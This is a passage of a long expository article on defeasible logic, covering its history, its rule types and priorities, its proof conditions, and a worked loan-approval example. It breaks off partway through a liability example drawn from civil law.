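# Defeasible Logic: How Rules with Exceptions Explain Their Conclusions

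## What is defeasible logic made of?

Defeasible logic is a family of formal systems for drawing conclusions from rules that have exceptions. The philosopher Donald Nute introduced it in the 1980s, and researchers have since used it to model regulations, contracts and business rules, where a general provision holds unless a special circumstance overrides it. The rules are named and written in a form people can read, and every conclusion has to meet explicit conditions on those rules. A program that uses such a system can therefore show which rules supported an answer and which opposing rules were overridden or never applied.

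### Rules with exceptions

Most lenders would accept the rule that lenders usually approve applicants with a stable income. Classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof, has no word for "usually", so the rule becomes "if an applicant has a stable income, the lender approves", with no exceptions. If the lender then learns that an applicant with a stable income defaulted on a loan last year, approval still follows, because in classical logic a new premise never removes a conclusion. Logicians call this property monotony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) states it formally: if Σ ⊢ φ, then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊢ φ. Whatever follows from a set of premises Σ also follows from Σ with any further premises Σ′ added.

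Mathematicians want this guarantee, but it is a nuisance for the lender. Adding a second classical rule, that lenders refuse applicants with a recent default, makes things worse. The applicant now qualifies for both approval and refusal, and classical logic permits any conclusion from a contradiction.

Writing every exception into a rule would make the rule impractical to use. *A tutorial on default reasoning* (Antoniou, 1998) gives the example of a lecturer who usually takes the bus to work. A strike is an exception, so the rule becomes "if going to work and there is no strike, take the bus". Being late and icy streets are also exceptions, and the list has no natural end. The larger problem is that the lecturer would have to establish that every obstacle on the list is absent before using the rule. That would mean phoning news agencies and listening to the radio each morning, and the lecturer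 would arrive in the afternoon, having missed the lecture and lost the job. Similarly, a lender with a rule of the form "stable income and no recent default and no …" would need proof that there were no recent defaults, even if nothing suggested there were any.

People presume that the case in front of them is normal and change their minds if it turns out otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines reasoning as defeasible when the argument is rationally compelling but not deductively valid. The premises support the conclusion, but the conclusion could be false even if they are true. Nute's *Defeasible reasoning* (1988) distinguishes this from bad deduction. A lender who approves an applicant because of a stable income, then withdraws the approval on learning of a default, made no logical mistake the first time.

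Some philosophers have doubted that there can be a *logic* of such reasoning. David Israel argued in 1980 that people's inferences are nonmonotonic but logic proper is not, and that the new systems rested on confusing the two. The usual reply is that a relation of defeasible consequence has uses apart from guiding beliefs, such as planning or working out what a story leaves unstated, and that many such relations share important formal properties with classical consequence. Explaining conclusions doesn't require settling this dispute, because a defeasible logic is as exact as a classical one. The same facts, rules and priorities always yield the same conclusions, so a conclusion disappears only when someone changes the input.

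### Where the logic came from

Philosophers studied this kind of reasoning long before anyone built a formal system for it. Aristotle recognised generalisations that hold only "for the most part". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed in 1949 that a claim can satisfy the standard definition of a contract and still fail because an exceptional condition defeats it. From the 1960s, the philosopher John Pollock developed a theory of what he called defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion, while an undercutting defeater is only a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in the case at hand. If a wall looks red, learning that the lamps in the room are red undercuts the inference that the wall is red, but gives no reason to think the wall is some other colour. Nute's logic has counterparts to both kinds of defeater.

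Researchers in artificial intelligence took up the subject because a program that acts in the world must assume many things it cannot check. By 1980 they had several formal systems, including Raymond Reiter's default logic. Nute's defeasible logic followed a few years later; Maier (2011), in *Interdefinability of Defeasible Logic and Logic Programming under the Well-Founded Semantics*, traces it to work of 1986. The logician David Billington, with Grigoris Antoniou, Michael Maher, Guido Governatori and others, then developed the variant that appears most often in the literature, and the notation below is theirs. One descendant, defeasible deontic logic, adds obligations, permissions and prohibitions. It is the target language in *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), a paper on using large language models to turn legal provisions into formal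 rules.

Nute wanted a logic that computers could run. Most of its rivals were hard to implement, but defeasible logic was "designed to be easily implementable right from the beginning", as Antoniou, Billington and colleagues write in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*. Maher proved in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* that the time needed to compute every conclusion grows in proportion to the size of the input. Antoniou describes an early application by Michael Covington, who specified the controller of an air conditioner in defeasible rules. One rule was to run the machine above 78 degrees, and another was not to run it between 78 and 81 degrees when the line voltage is low. These rules conflict at 79 degrees on low voltage. The conflict would make the specification inconsistent in classical logic, but defeasible logic can settle it with priorities. Running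 Covington's first draft also revealed a missing rule.

Reiter's default logic is an older, close relative of defeasible logic. It uses rules called defaults, such as "if I have to go to work, and nothing I know rules out the bus, I take the bus". In its original form, it has no priorities between rules. When one default supports a statement and another opposes it, a reasoner may apply either, which leads to two rival sets of conclusions. In defeasible logic the two rules block each other, and neither conclusion follows until someone states which rule is stronger.

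The other relative is the inheritance network, a diagram in which links such as "penguins are birds" and "birds usually fly" connect categories. The more specific category prevails automatically, so what holds of penguins overrides what holds of birds. According to Maher, defeasible logic replaces this built-in preference with priorities set by whoever writes the rules, and it adds a kind of rule that can only block conclusions. Supplying the priorities is extra work, but it helps with explanation because a program can point to an explicit priority in its input.

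### The five ingredients

The smallest unit is the literal, a simple statement or its negation, such as *flies* or ¬*flies* ("does not fly"). Every rule has a label, a set of conditions, an arrow, and a single literal as its conclusion. The type of arrow shows how much force the rule has.

Facts are statements that the logic treats as beyond dispute, such as *emu(tweety)*, "Tweety is an emu".

A strict rule, written with the arrow →, is a rule in the classical sense. If its conditions are certain, so is its conclusion. For example, *emu(X) → bird(X)* means that all emus are birds, where X stands for any individual. *A Flexible Framework for Defeasible Logics*, by Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, uses facts and strict rules for matters of definition, so the logic has no way to repair a contradiction among them, which makes it risky to use → for a rule that has exceptions.

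A defeasible rule, written with ⇒, gives a conclusion that normally holds but that contrary evidence can overturn. For example, *bird(X) ⇒ flies(X)* means that birds typically fly. Maher (2024), in *Which are the True Defeasible Logics?*, calls such rules of thumb "unsound, in general, even if usually valid", and adds that hardly any statement other than a definition holds without exception. Most rules in a realistic application will therefore be defeasible.

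Defeaters carry the arrow ⇝. *heavy(X) ⇝ ¬flies(X)* means that a heavy animal might not be able to fly. Weight alone is no proof that an animal is flightless, so the rule can never establish ¬*flies*; all it can do is stand in the way of *flies*. Maier suggests a convenient way to read the three arrows aloud: "definitely" for →, "normally" for ⇒, and "maybe" for ⇝. (Pollock's word "defeater" is wider. It covers any consideration that defeats an inference, including a full argument for the opposite.)

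The superiority relation, written >, settles conflicts between rules. Let *r* be the rule that birds typically fly and *r′* the rule that a bird with a broken wing typically does not. Both rules apply to a bird with a broken wing, so without further information the logic draws no conclusion about whether it flies. If we add *r′ > r*, the logic concludes that the bird does not fly. A priority has an effect only between rules with opposite conclusions. The relation must contain no cycles, so *r > r′* and *r′ > r* cannot both hold. It records which rule is stronger, but not by how much.

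A defeasible theory is a triple (F, R, >), where F is a set of facts, R is a set of rules of all three kinds, and > is a superiority relation.

### A lending policy

The example from here on is a small theory about loans. It concerns a single applicant, so its rules don't need the variable X. A comma between conditions means "and".

```
s1:  under_18                  →  ¬approve
r1:  stable_income, low_debt   ⇒  approve
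r2:  recent_default            ⇒  ¬approve
r3:  stable_income, guarantor  ⇒  approve
d1:  unverified_documents      ⇝  ¬approve

r2 > r1
r3 > r2
```

Rule s1 means that the lender definitely does not approve an applicant under 18. Rule r1 means that the lender normally approves an applicant who has a stable income and low debt. Rule r2 means that the lender normally refuses an applicant who has recently defaulted on a loan. Rule r3 means that the lender normally approves an applicant who has a stable income and a guarantor, someone who has promised to repay the loan if the borrower does not. The defeater d1 means that if the applicant's documents are unverified, maybe the lender should not approve. Missing verification can prevent an approval, but it is not a reason to refuse.

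Under the policy's two priorities, a recent default outweighs a stable income with low debt, and a stable income with a guarantor outweighs a recent default. So r2 is an exception to r1, and r3 is an exception to that exception. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) highlights this layering as something the logic represents naturally. A priority between r1 and r3 would have no effect, since both favour approval. Neither of the two priorities involves d1.

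The list leaves out the facts because they change with each applicant, while the rules and priorities stay the same. One applicant's file might contain *stable_income* and *low_debt*; another's might also contain *recent_default*.

The logic does not determine which arrow s1 should use. The lender in this example makes no exceptions for age, so s1 can use →. A rule with exceptions needs ⇒, as in Antoniou's legal example, where contracts with minors are usually unenforceable, except when they regulate the repayment of an educational loan. In the lender's rules, ¬*approve* stands for a refusal, which needs its own support. Failing to establish *approve* does not establish ¬*approve*, so a theory may establish neither.

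### What "transparent" means

People praise rule-based systems for being transparent, which can mean three different things. The one that concerns the logic itself is faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the steps that actually produced the answer. Defeasible logic is well suited to this because an explanation can report all or part of the proof itself. Antoniou and colleagues define a proof, or derivation, as a finite sequence of conclusions, each of which meets stated conditions on the facts, the rules and the earlier conclusions. By contrast, suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant on a hunch, then finds a recent default in the file and uses it to justify the refusal. The default may be a good reason to refuse, but the explanation is unfaithful because the default is not why this officer refused.

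A faithful explanation can still accompany a wrong answer. If the file lists a default that belongs to somebody else of the same name, an explanation that names r2 and that entry reports the reasoning exactly, but the refusal is still wrong. The logic also cannot determine whether r2 is fair or what counts as a "stable" income, because *stable_income* is only a symbol in the logic and a person has to decide when it applies. Antoniou counts neglect of how a statute's terms should be interpreted among the reasons why most early attempts to program the law failed. Maier points out that even with sound rules and true facts, a conclusion can be justified and false, because a rule that holds normally will sometimes fail. A faithful explanation does show the applicant the entry and the rule behind the refusal, so the applicant can dispute either one.

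An explanation can be faithful and correct and still mean nothing to its reader. Maier finds "birds usually fly", written with ⇒, easier to grasp than the equivalent in logic programming, where a bird flies if the program fails to prove that it does not. But that is one specialist's impression of single rules, and a long derivation from hundreds of rules may be harder to follow. Presentation also seems to matter a good deal. Antoniou recounts how Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, asked his students to rank several nonmonotonic formalisms by difficulty. They ranked default logic second hardest, much harder than autoepistemic logic. However, Levesque had taught default logic through a definition that requires guessing at solutions, and had given the students a clear step-by-step method for autoepistemic logic. The survey was informal, and its subjects were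 students learning formalisms, not applicants reading a decision about their loan.

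## How does the logic decide what follows from the rules?

Defeasible logic settles whether the lender approves an applicant by building a proof. A proof is a finite list, and each line in it must meet a condition on the facts, the rules and the lines above. A line is a literal with one of four tags in front of it:

- +Δq: q is certain, because facts and strict rules alone prove it.
- −Δq: facts and strict rules demonstrably cannot prove q.
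- +∂q: q holds defeasibly, after the proof has dealt with everything that speaks against it.
- −∂q: q demonstrably does not hold, even defeasibly.

The minus sign is part of the tag and differs from the negation ¬. The line −∂*recent_default* means that the lender's file and rules do not sufficiently support the conclusion that the applicant recently defaulted, whereas the literal ¬*recent_default* means that the applicant did not recently default.

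### The four conditions

A(r) is the set of conditions of rule r, and P is the proof so far. ∼q is the opposite of q, so ∼*approve* is ¬*approve* and ∼¬*approve* is *approve*. R[q] contains every rule whose conclusion is q, Rs[q] contains only the strict ones, and Rsd[q] contains the strict and defeasible ones but no defeaters. ∃ means "there is some", ∀ means "for every" and ∈ means "is in".

In the standard version of the logic, by Antoniou and colleagues, certainty works as follows:

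```
Add +Δq to P if
    q ∈ F, or
    ∃r ∈ Rs[q] ∀a ∈ A(r): +Δa ∈ P

Add −Δq to P if
    q ∉ F, and
    ∀r ∈ Rs[q] ∃a ∈ A(r): −Δa ∈ P
```

A literal q is certain if it is a fact, or if there is a strict rule for q all of whose conditions are certain. This is ordinary deduction, so reasons for the opposite conclusion don't affect it. We can prove that q is not certain if q is not a fact and every strict rule for q has at least one condition that an earlier line of the proof showed not to be certain.

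Defeasible proof has to consider the other side as well:

```
Add +∂q to P if either
  (1)  +Δq ∈ P, or
  (2)  all of the following hold:
       (2.1)  ∃r ∈ Rsd[q] ∀a ∈ A(r): +∂a ∈ P
       (2.2)  −Δ∼q ∈ P
       (2.3)  ∀s ∈ R[∼q] either
              (2.3.1)  ∃a ∈ A(s): −∂a ∈ P, or
              (2.3.2)  ∃t ∈ Rsd[q] such that
                       ∀a ∈ A(t): +∂a ∈ P, and t > s
```

Clause (1) makes every certain literal hold defeasibly too. Otherwise, q needs an applicable rule, which is a strict or defeasible rule whose conditions all carry +∂ on earlier lines (2.1). The proof must also have shown that the opposite of q is not certain (2.2). Finally, every rule for the opposite must be either discarded or beaten by a superior applicable rule for q (2.3). A rule is discarded if an earlier line has −∂ for at least one of its conditions, so a rule whose status is still open must be beaten.

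Rules that oppose q come from R, which includes defeaters, while the rules that support q or beat its opponents come from Rsd, which does not. So d1 can block an approval but can never produce a refusal.

The last condition covers failure:

```
Add −∂q to P if both
  (1)  −Δq ∈ P, and
  (2)  at least one of the following holds:
       (2.1)  ∀r ∈ Rsd[q] ∃a ∈ A(r): −∂a ∈ P
       (2.2)  +Δ∼q ∈ P
       (2.3)  ∃s ∈ R[∼q] such that
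              (2.3.1)  ∀a ∈ A(s): +∂a ∈ P, and
              (2.3.2)  ∀t ∈ Rsd[q] either
                       ∃a ∈ A(t): −∂a ∈ P, or not t > s
```

In words, q is not certain, and at least one of three other conditions holds: every rule that could establish q is discarded, the opposite of q is certain, or there is an applicable rule for the opposite and every rule for q is either discarded or not superior to that rule.

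Maher derives the condition for −∂ from the one for +∂ by swapping "and" with "or", "some" with "every" and plus with minus, and negating whatever carries no tag, so that t > s becomes "not t > s". Applying the same steps twice gives back the original. The condition for −Δ comes from the one for +Δ in the same way. Researchers call this the principle of strong negation, and it explains why a defeasible logic can give reasons for a negative answer. As Antoniou, Billington and colleagues explain in *Embedding Defeasible Logic into Logic Programming*, a line with −∂ is the outcome of a constructive proof that has gone through all the ways to derive the literal and ruled out each of them, not just a failed search.

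### Three loan files

Take an applicant whose file contains only *stable_income* and *low_debt*. The full proof of approval has twelve lines:

```
 1.  +Δ stable_income          fact
 2.  +Δ low_debt               fact
 3.  +∂ stable_income          from 1
 4.  +∂ low_debt               from 2
 5.  −Δ under_18               not a fact, no strict rule for it
 6.  −∂ under_18               from 5, no rule for it
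 7.  −Δ ¬approve               not a fact; s1 fails by 5
 8.  −Δ recent_default         not a fact, no strict rule for it
 9.  −∂ recent_default         from 8, no rule for it
10.  −Δ unverified_documents   not a fact, no strict rule for it
11.  −∂ unverified_documents   from 10, no rule for it
12.  +∂ approve                r1 applicable (3, 4)
                               ¬approve not certain (7)
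                               s1 discarded (6)
                               r2 discarded (9)
                               d1 discarded (11)
```

Rule r1 is applicable and all three rules for ¬*approve* are discarded, so the proof doesn't use any priorities. Rule r3, which also supports *approve*, is discarded because the file names no guarantor. The proof doesn't need to show this, since only the rules against a conclusion have to be discarded or overridden.

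Seven of the twelve lines record failures to prove something, and these take little work. No fact or rule in the theory has *recent_default* as its conclusion, so lines 8 and 9 follow at once, and the lender needs no evidence of a clean credit history. However, this means the logic treats a file that nobody checked for defaults the same as one that somebody checked and found clean.

Now add *recent_default* to the facts. Line 8 requires that *recent_default* is not a fact, so it is no longer available, and lines 9 and 12 go with it. This is the point at which a new premise removes an old conclusion. A new proof leads to refusal:

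```
1.  +Δ recent_default          fact
2.  +∂ recent_default          from 1
3.  −Δ approve                 not a fact, no strict rule for it
4.  −Δ guarantor               not a fact, no strict rule for it
5.  −∂ guarantor               from 4, no rule for it
6.  +∂ ¬approve                r2 applicable (2)
                               approve not certain (3)
                               r1 beaten: r2 applicable (2), r2 > r1
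                               r3 discarded (5)
```

The opponents are now the rules for approval. Rule r3 is discarded. Rule r1 is applicable, since the stable income and the low debt are still in the file, but r2 beats it. Rules s1 and d1 are discarded, which makes no difference because, like r2, they oppose approval.

The proof does not use the applicant's income or debt. Clause (2.3.2) requires only that an applicable rule be superior to r1, and r2 would meet that requirement whether or not r1 applied. To tell the applicant "you would have qualified but for the default", a program must therefore also prove +∂*stable_income* and +∂*low_debt*.

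The same theory yields −∂*approve* because approval is not certain, r2 is an applicable rule against it, r1 is not superior to r2, and r3 is discarded. Without the priority r2 > r1, the theory would yield both −∂*approve* and −∂¬*approve*, so the lender would have no answer.

Finally, add *guarantor*, so that the file lists a stable income, low debt, a recent default and a guarantor:

```
 1.  +Δ stable_income          fact
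 2.  +∂ stable_income          from 1
 3.  +Δ guarantor              fact
 4.  +∂ guarantor              from 3
 5.  −Δ under_18               not a fact, no strict rule for it
 6.  −∂ under_18               from 5, no rule for it
 7.  −Δ ¬approve               not a fact; s1 fails by 5
 8.  −Δ unverified_documents   not a fact, no strict rule for it
 9.  −∂ unverified_documents   from 8, no rule for it
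10.  +∂ approve                r3 applicable (2, 4)
                               ¬approve not certain (7)
                               s1 discarded (6)
                               r2 beaten: r3 applicable (2, 4), r3 > r2
                               d1 discarded (9)
```

Rules r1, r2 and r3 all apply. Rule r2 still beats r1, but r3 beats r2, and s1 and d1 are discarded, so no opposing rule is left undefeated. The logic can now prove −∂¬*approve*, meaning that refusal is not defeasibly provable, because r3 applies, r2 is not superior to it, and s1 is discarded.

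Conclusions can differ from one file to the next, but they never change during a proof. Antoniou and colleagues point out that once a line shows that a rule is discarded for a given file, the rule stays discarded, because the line rests on a proof about the whole theory and not on how far the reasoner has got. A program can therefore quote any line of a finished proof, since no later line can withdraw it.

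### Rules that win together

In the last file, r3 both supports approval and beats r2, but the conditions allow a different rule to do each. The supporting rule could have been r1, even though r2 is superior to r1, because clause (2.3.2) lets any applicable rule for approval, not just the supporting rule, be the one that beats r2. So the same conclusion has two proofs, and a program that turns proofs into readable explanations has to choose between them.

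The principle behind this is team defeat, and the standard example is the platypus. A platypus is a monotreme and has fur, which speaks for its being a mammal. It also lays eggs and has a bill, which speaks against. The rules carry the letter m here to keep them apart from the lender's:

```
m1:  monotreme   ⇒  mammal
m2:  has_fur     ⇒  mammal
m3:  lays_eggs   ⇒  ¬mammal
m4:  has_bill    ⇒  ¬mammal

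m1 > m3
m2 > m4
```

All four rules are applicable. Neither rule for *mammal* is superior to both opponents, since m1 is not ranked against m4, nor m2 against m3. But clause (2.3) only requires that each opponent be beaten by some applicable rule for *mammal*. Since m1 is superior to m3 and m2 is superior to m4, the logic concludes +∂*mammal*. It cannot conclude +∂¬*mammal* in the same way, because neither rule for ¬*mammal* is superior to any other rule.

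The rule m1 can support the conclusion *mammal* even though nobody has said whether being a monotreme outweighs having a bill. Having fur outweighs having a bill, so m4 is defeated whichever rule one calls the main argument for *mammal*. I think this reasoning is sound as long as the priorities are right, but an explanation of a team's victory must then list several priorities, one for each opposing rule. Not every formalism works this way. *Annotated Defeasible Logic* (2017) presents the standard logic alongside variants in which one rule has to overcome all its competitors alone.

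### When a strict rule loses

Rule s1, which refuses applicants under 18, is strict. If *under_18* is a fact, then +Δ¬*approve* follows directly, and clause (2.2) rules out approval. Neither a guarantor nor any priority would change this.

The lender may not have a birth date, though. Suppose the file shows only that the applicant holds a student account, and that the policy has gained a rule of thumb for such cases:

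```
r4:  student_account  ⇒  under_18
```

The logic now concludes +∂*under_18* and −Δ*under_18*, meaning that the applicant is presumably, but not certainly, under 18. The strict rule s1 is applicable in the defeasible part of the logic, where strict rules behave exactly like defeasible ones. If the applicant also has a stable income and low debt, r1 is applicable as well, and because no priority ranks the two rules, neither approval nor refusal follows. If the lender had written r1 > s1, the defeasible rule r1 would override the strict rule s1, and the applicant would get the loan.

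The arrow → means that the conclusion holds whenever the conditions do, but the conclusion can be no more certain than the conditions. A conclusion drawn from a presumption about age is therefore also a presumption, and it must be checked against the other presumptions in the file.

The result is still uncomfortable, because the logic accepts that the applicant is under 18 and contains a rule that the lender definitely refuses such applicants, yet it does not accept the refusal. Antoniou and colleagues concede that their treatment of strict rules may look confusing and counterintuitive, and they call theories that rank strict rules in the superiority relation somewhat misleading. Their remedy is a normal form that replaces each strict rule with a strict copy, used only to prove definite conclusions, and a defeasible copy, which keeps the old name and any priorities. The conclusions stay the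 same, but the rewritten rules make it clear that the defeasible copy may be overridden. Maher, in the paper on linear complexity, mentions variants in which strict rules automatically outrank defeasible ones.

### Circular rules

The conditions for failure do not cover every case. In a theory with no facts and the single rule p → p, nothing supports p, yet the logic cannot prove −Δp. To prove it, one must first show that the rule's condition is not certain. That condition is p, so −Δp would have to appear in the proof before itself. The logic cannot prove +Δp for the same reason, so a program has no proof to quote for either conclusion.

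Altogether there are six things that can happen to a literal. Antoniou and colleagues give a minimal theory for each, in which a rule with nothing before its arrow has no conditions and so always applies:

| What the logic proves about p | Smallest theory |
|---|---|
| +Δp and +∂p | → p |
| +∂p and −Δp | ⇒ p |
| +∂p, and nothing about certainty | ⇒ p together with p → p |
| −Δp and −∂p | no rules at all |
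| −Δp, and nothing about defeasible proof | p ⇒ p |
| nothing | p → p |

In *A Model-Theoretic Semantics for Defeasible Logic*, Maher (2002) interprets the gaps as statements that a reasoner neither believes nor disbelieves.

Nobody writes p → p on purpose. Circles arise when several people contribute rules, and then they can affect conclusions some distance away. Suppose the lender has two branches that copy each other's warnings:

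```
c1:  flagged_north  ⇒  flagged_south
c2:  flagged_south  ⇒  flagged_north
c3:  flagged_north  ⇒  ¬approve
```

Neither branch has flagged the applicant with the stable income and low debt. Approval requires c3 to be discarded or beaten, and no priority ranks r1 above c3. Discarding c3 requires −∂*flagged_north*, which requires −∂*flagged_south*, which in turn requires −∂*flagged_north*. So +∂*approve*, which previously had a twelve-line proof, can no longer be proved. Nor can −∂*approve*, because r1 is applicable and no opposing rule is. The logic does prove −∂¬*approve*, since r1 applies, s1 and r2 are discarded, and c3 is not superior to r1. A program could explain to this applicant why there is no refusal, but it could give no reason for the missing approval.

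Circles are easy to detect in advance. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues draw a graph with an arrow from the conclusion of each rule to each of its conditions, counting a statement and its negation as one point. They prove that if the graph has no cycle, the logic yields either +Δ or −Δ, and either +∂ or −∂, for every literal. The lending policy's graph has no cycle, because none of its rules has a condition that another rule concludes. Some related logics treat circular reasoning as a failure to prove, which would discard c3 and restore the approval.

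### Can the logic contradict itself?

A proof is a poor explanation if the same theory also proves the contrary. Two results rule this out, within limits. *Defeasible Logic is Stable* (Billington, 1993) contains the original proofs.

Coherence means that no literal can be both proved and shown to be unprovable, so a theory never yields both +∂q and −∂q, or both +Δq and −Δq. Maher considers it the most important property of a defeasible logic, because without it the minus tags would not have their intended meaning.

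If a theory yields both a literal and its opposite as defeasible conclusions (+∂q and +∂∼q), then both also follow from its facts and strict rules alone (+Δq and +Δ∼q). Defeasible reasoning is therefore consistent in the sense that it never introduces a contradiction.

To see why this holds, suppose a theory proved both approval and refusal defeasibly, with neither of them certain. Approval then has an applicable rule. By coherence, the proof of refusal cannot discard that rule, so some applicable rule for refusal must be superior to it. For the same reason, some applicable rule for approval must be superior to that one, and so on. The theory has finitely many rules, so a rule must eventually repeat, and the superiority relation then contains a cycle, which the logic forbids. If only one of the two conclusions were certain, clause (2.2) would block the other.

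This argument depends on the ban on cycles. If the rules ⇒ p and ⇒ ¬p were each superior to the other, each would beat its only opponent, and the logic would yield both +∂p and +∂¬p.

Facts can still contradict each other. If a clerk enters both *stable_income* and ¬*stable_income*, both are certain, and by clause (1) both hold defeasibly. In classical logic, every conclusion would then follow. In defeasible logic, conclusions that do not depend on the applicant's income are unaffected, as Maher's paper on semantics explains. But rule r1 still applies, because *stable_income* is proved, so an applicant with low debt is approved, and the proof is valid even though it never includes the contradicting entry. A program built on this logic should therefore check the facts for contradictions separately.

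### Why the computation is fast

A theory's extension is the set of all its tagged conclusions, and each theory has exactly one extension. Maher proved that a program can compute the extension of a theory without variables in linear time, O(N), where N is the number of symbols in the theory.

The method first translates the theory into an equivalent one without priorities or defeaters, using extra rules and literals to simulate them. It then simplifies the rules step by step. When it proves a literal, it deletes that literal from the conditions of all rules. When it shows that a literal is unprovable, it deletes every rule that has the literal as a condition. A rule with no conditions left provides a reason for its conclusion, and a literal with no rules left for it has no reason in its favour. A literal gets +∂ if it has a reason and its opposite has none and is not certain.

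For the applicant with only a stable income and low debt, the priorities have no effect, so the translation can be skipped. The program deletes *stable_income* and *low_debt* from r1, leaving it with no conditions. It finds that *under_18*, *recent_default*, *guarantor* and *unverified_documents* can't be proved, so it deletes s1, r2, r3 and d1. Only r1 is left, so *approve* gets +∂.

The program deletes each rule and each occurrence of a literal at most once. Linked lists connect all the occurrences of each literal, so the program never has to search for them. The total work is therefore proportional to the size of the translated theory, which is at most a constant factor larger than the original.

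Maher traces the logic's speed to the logic itself. The rules that can oppose q are exactly the rules for ∼q, and they are known before the reasoning starts. Each rule contributes to team defeat separately, so there is no need to compare teams in all their combinations. The logic also does not look for circles, which saves time but leaves the applicant of the two branches without an answer. Maher expects a variant that treats circles as failures to take quadratic time. Default logic is much harder. Even when its facts and defaults are restricted to a simpler form than defeasible rules have, deciding what holds in all of its rival sets of conclusions is co-NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time in the worst case.

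A linear-time algorithm can still be slow if its constant factor is large. Delores, Tristan Miller's implementation of the algorithm, ran quickly on large theories of a simple kind, but its initial translation of priorities and defeaters was slow. Later algorithms, such as those in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012), build on Maher's and handle the superiority relation directly.

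Variables are the greater difficulty. A rule such as "whoever shares an address with a defaulter is a risk" stands for one rule per pair of people. To show that a particular applicant is *not* a risk on this ground, the program must check everybody who might share the address. Maher, Tachmazidis and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning*, calculate that with 100,000 names in the data and three such extra variables in a rule, a single negative conclusion takes 10¹⁵ checks. They designed a new logic that does without proofs of failure, and it handled a billion facts. But the proof lines it omits would have recorded why an opposing rule did not apply, which is part of what a refused applicant might want to know.

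## What do defeaters and priorities add?

With the priority r2 > r1, the lender refuses an applicant who has a stable income, low debt and a recent default. With no priority between the two rules, the applicant gets no answer, and with r1 > r2 the logic proves approval. The facts and rules are the same in all three cases, so they cannot explain the refusal on their own. The explanation must also include the priority, which means that this lender ranks a recent default above a stable income with low debt. The applicant can then dispute that ranking, even if the default is real.

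Calegari, Contissa and colleagues (2019), in *Defeasible Systems in Legal Reasoning*, found the same pattern in a malpractice case. One expert testifies that a doctor harmed a patient, which supports liability. Another testifies that the doctor followed the medical guidelines, which supports the opposite. A defeasible logic program answered "no" when asked whether the doctor was liable, and also when asked whether the doctor was not liable. Once they ranked the rule against liability above the rule for it, the program answered that the doctor was not liable. They also tried answer set programming, whose standard format has no priorities between rules, so they had to write the exception into a rule as an extra condition. Adding another exception would mean editing that rule again.

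Pollock (1994) argues in *Justification and Defeat* that a reasoner should not pick a side when the evidence is even. If two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, a sensible person believes neither. Some researchers have preferred reasoners that pick a side, because someone who has to act does better to choose than to do nothing, as when two picnic sites are equally good. Pollock answers that treating the wrong one of two equally likely diseases could do grave harm. The reasoner should record the tie and leave the choice of action to a separate step. For the lender, "no answer" means that the policy does not settle the case, and the lender can then send the file to a manager or ask for more papers.

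### A rule that only blocks

If an applicant has a stable income, low debt and unverified documents, rule r1 supports approval and the defeater d1 opposes it. No priority ranks r1 above d1, so the logic proves −∂*approve*. It also proves −∂¬*approve*, because s1 and r2, the only rules that could establish a refusal, are discarded. The case stays open even if the applicant has a guarantor, since r3 outranks r2 but not d1. If the lender wants a guarantor to make up for unverified documents, it has to add r3 > d1.

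The opposite priority, d1 > r1, would change nothing, because a defeater cannot beat an opponent however high its rank.

Suppose the lender replaces d1 with a defeasible rule that has the same condition and the same conclusion:

```
r5:  unverified_documents  ⇒  ¬approve
```

For this applicant the tags stay the same, because r1 and r5 block each other, but the reasons behind them differ. Under d1, the lender can tell the applicant that nothing in the file counts towards a refusal. Under r5, the file does contain a ground for refusal, and only the income and debt record blocks it.

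Other files, or added priorities, bring out a difference in the result as well:

| Facts in the file | With d1 | With r5 | With r5, r5 > r1 and r5 > r3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *stable_income*, *low_debt*, *unverified_documents* | open | open | refused |
| *unverified_documents* only | open | refused | refused |
| *recent_default*, *unverified_documents* | refused | refused | refused |

In the second row, nothing supports approval, so r5 is unopposed and yields a refusal, while d1 has nothing to block and yields no conclusion. In the third row, r2 produces the refusal by itself. The choice of arrow therefore records whether the lender treats missing papers as a reason to refuse or only as a reason to wait, which the lender has to decide anyway.

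### Why "undercutting" is a misleading name

Rules with the arrow ⇝ are often called "undercutting defeaters", a term Maier also uses. It comes from Pollock, whose undercutting defeaters attack one particular inference. The red lamps undermine the inference from how the wall looks to its colour, but they don't affect other evidence about the wall, such as a receipt for red paint. The defeater d1, by contrast, attacks the conclusion *approve*, whichever rule supports it.

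Suppose the lender reads an applicant's debts from a national register, and the applicant moved from abroad last month. A low figure in the register now means little. This is an objection to r1, which relies on low debt, but not to r3, which relies on a guarantor. The defeater *newly_arrived* ⇝ ¬*approve* would block both. To attack r1 alone, the policy needs a literal meaning that r1 is usable:

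```
r1:  stable_income, low_debt, r1_usable  ⇒  approve
o1:                                      ⇒  r1_usable
u1:  newly_arrived                       ⇝  ¬r1_usable
```

Rule o1 has no conditions, so r1 is normally usable. For a newcomer, u1 blocks *r1_usable*, so r1 is discarded and r3 can still lead to approval. A defeater can thus undercut a rule, provided it targets one of the rule's conditions. ASPIC+, a framework for building and comparing arguments, has undercutting built in. A defeasible rule r can have a name, n(r), which Lam, Governatori and Riveret (2016), in *On ASPIC+ and Defeasible Logic*, read as "r is applicable". In *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018), an argument undercuts another if its conclusion contradicts the name of a defeasible rule that the other uses.

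The two kinds of attack also differ in what happens afterwards. Sartor, who studies legal reasoning as an exchange of arguments, takes three simplified norms from Italian civil law. A person who culpably damages another is liable. A person who lacks capacity is not liable, and this norm takes priority over the first. The third norm removes the excuse if the incapacity was the person's own fault, for example through taking illegal drugs. Sartor treats the third norm as an undercutter. It puts the second out of action, and the first again makes the person liable. Now write the third norm as a defeater instead:

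```
f1:  culpable_damage       ⇒  liable
f2:  incapable             ⇒  ¬liable
f3:  incapable_by_fault    ⇝  liable

f2 > f1
```

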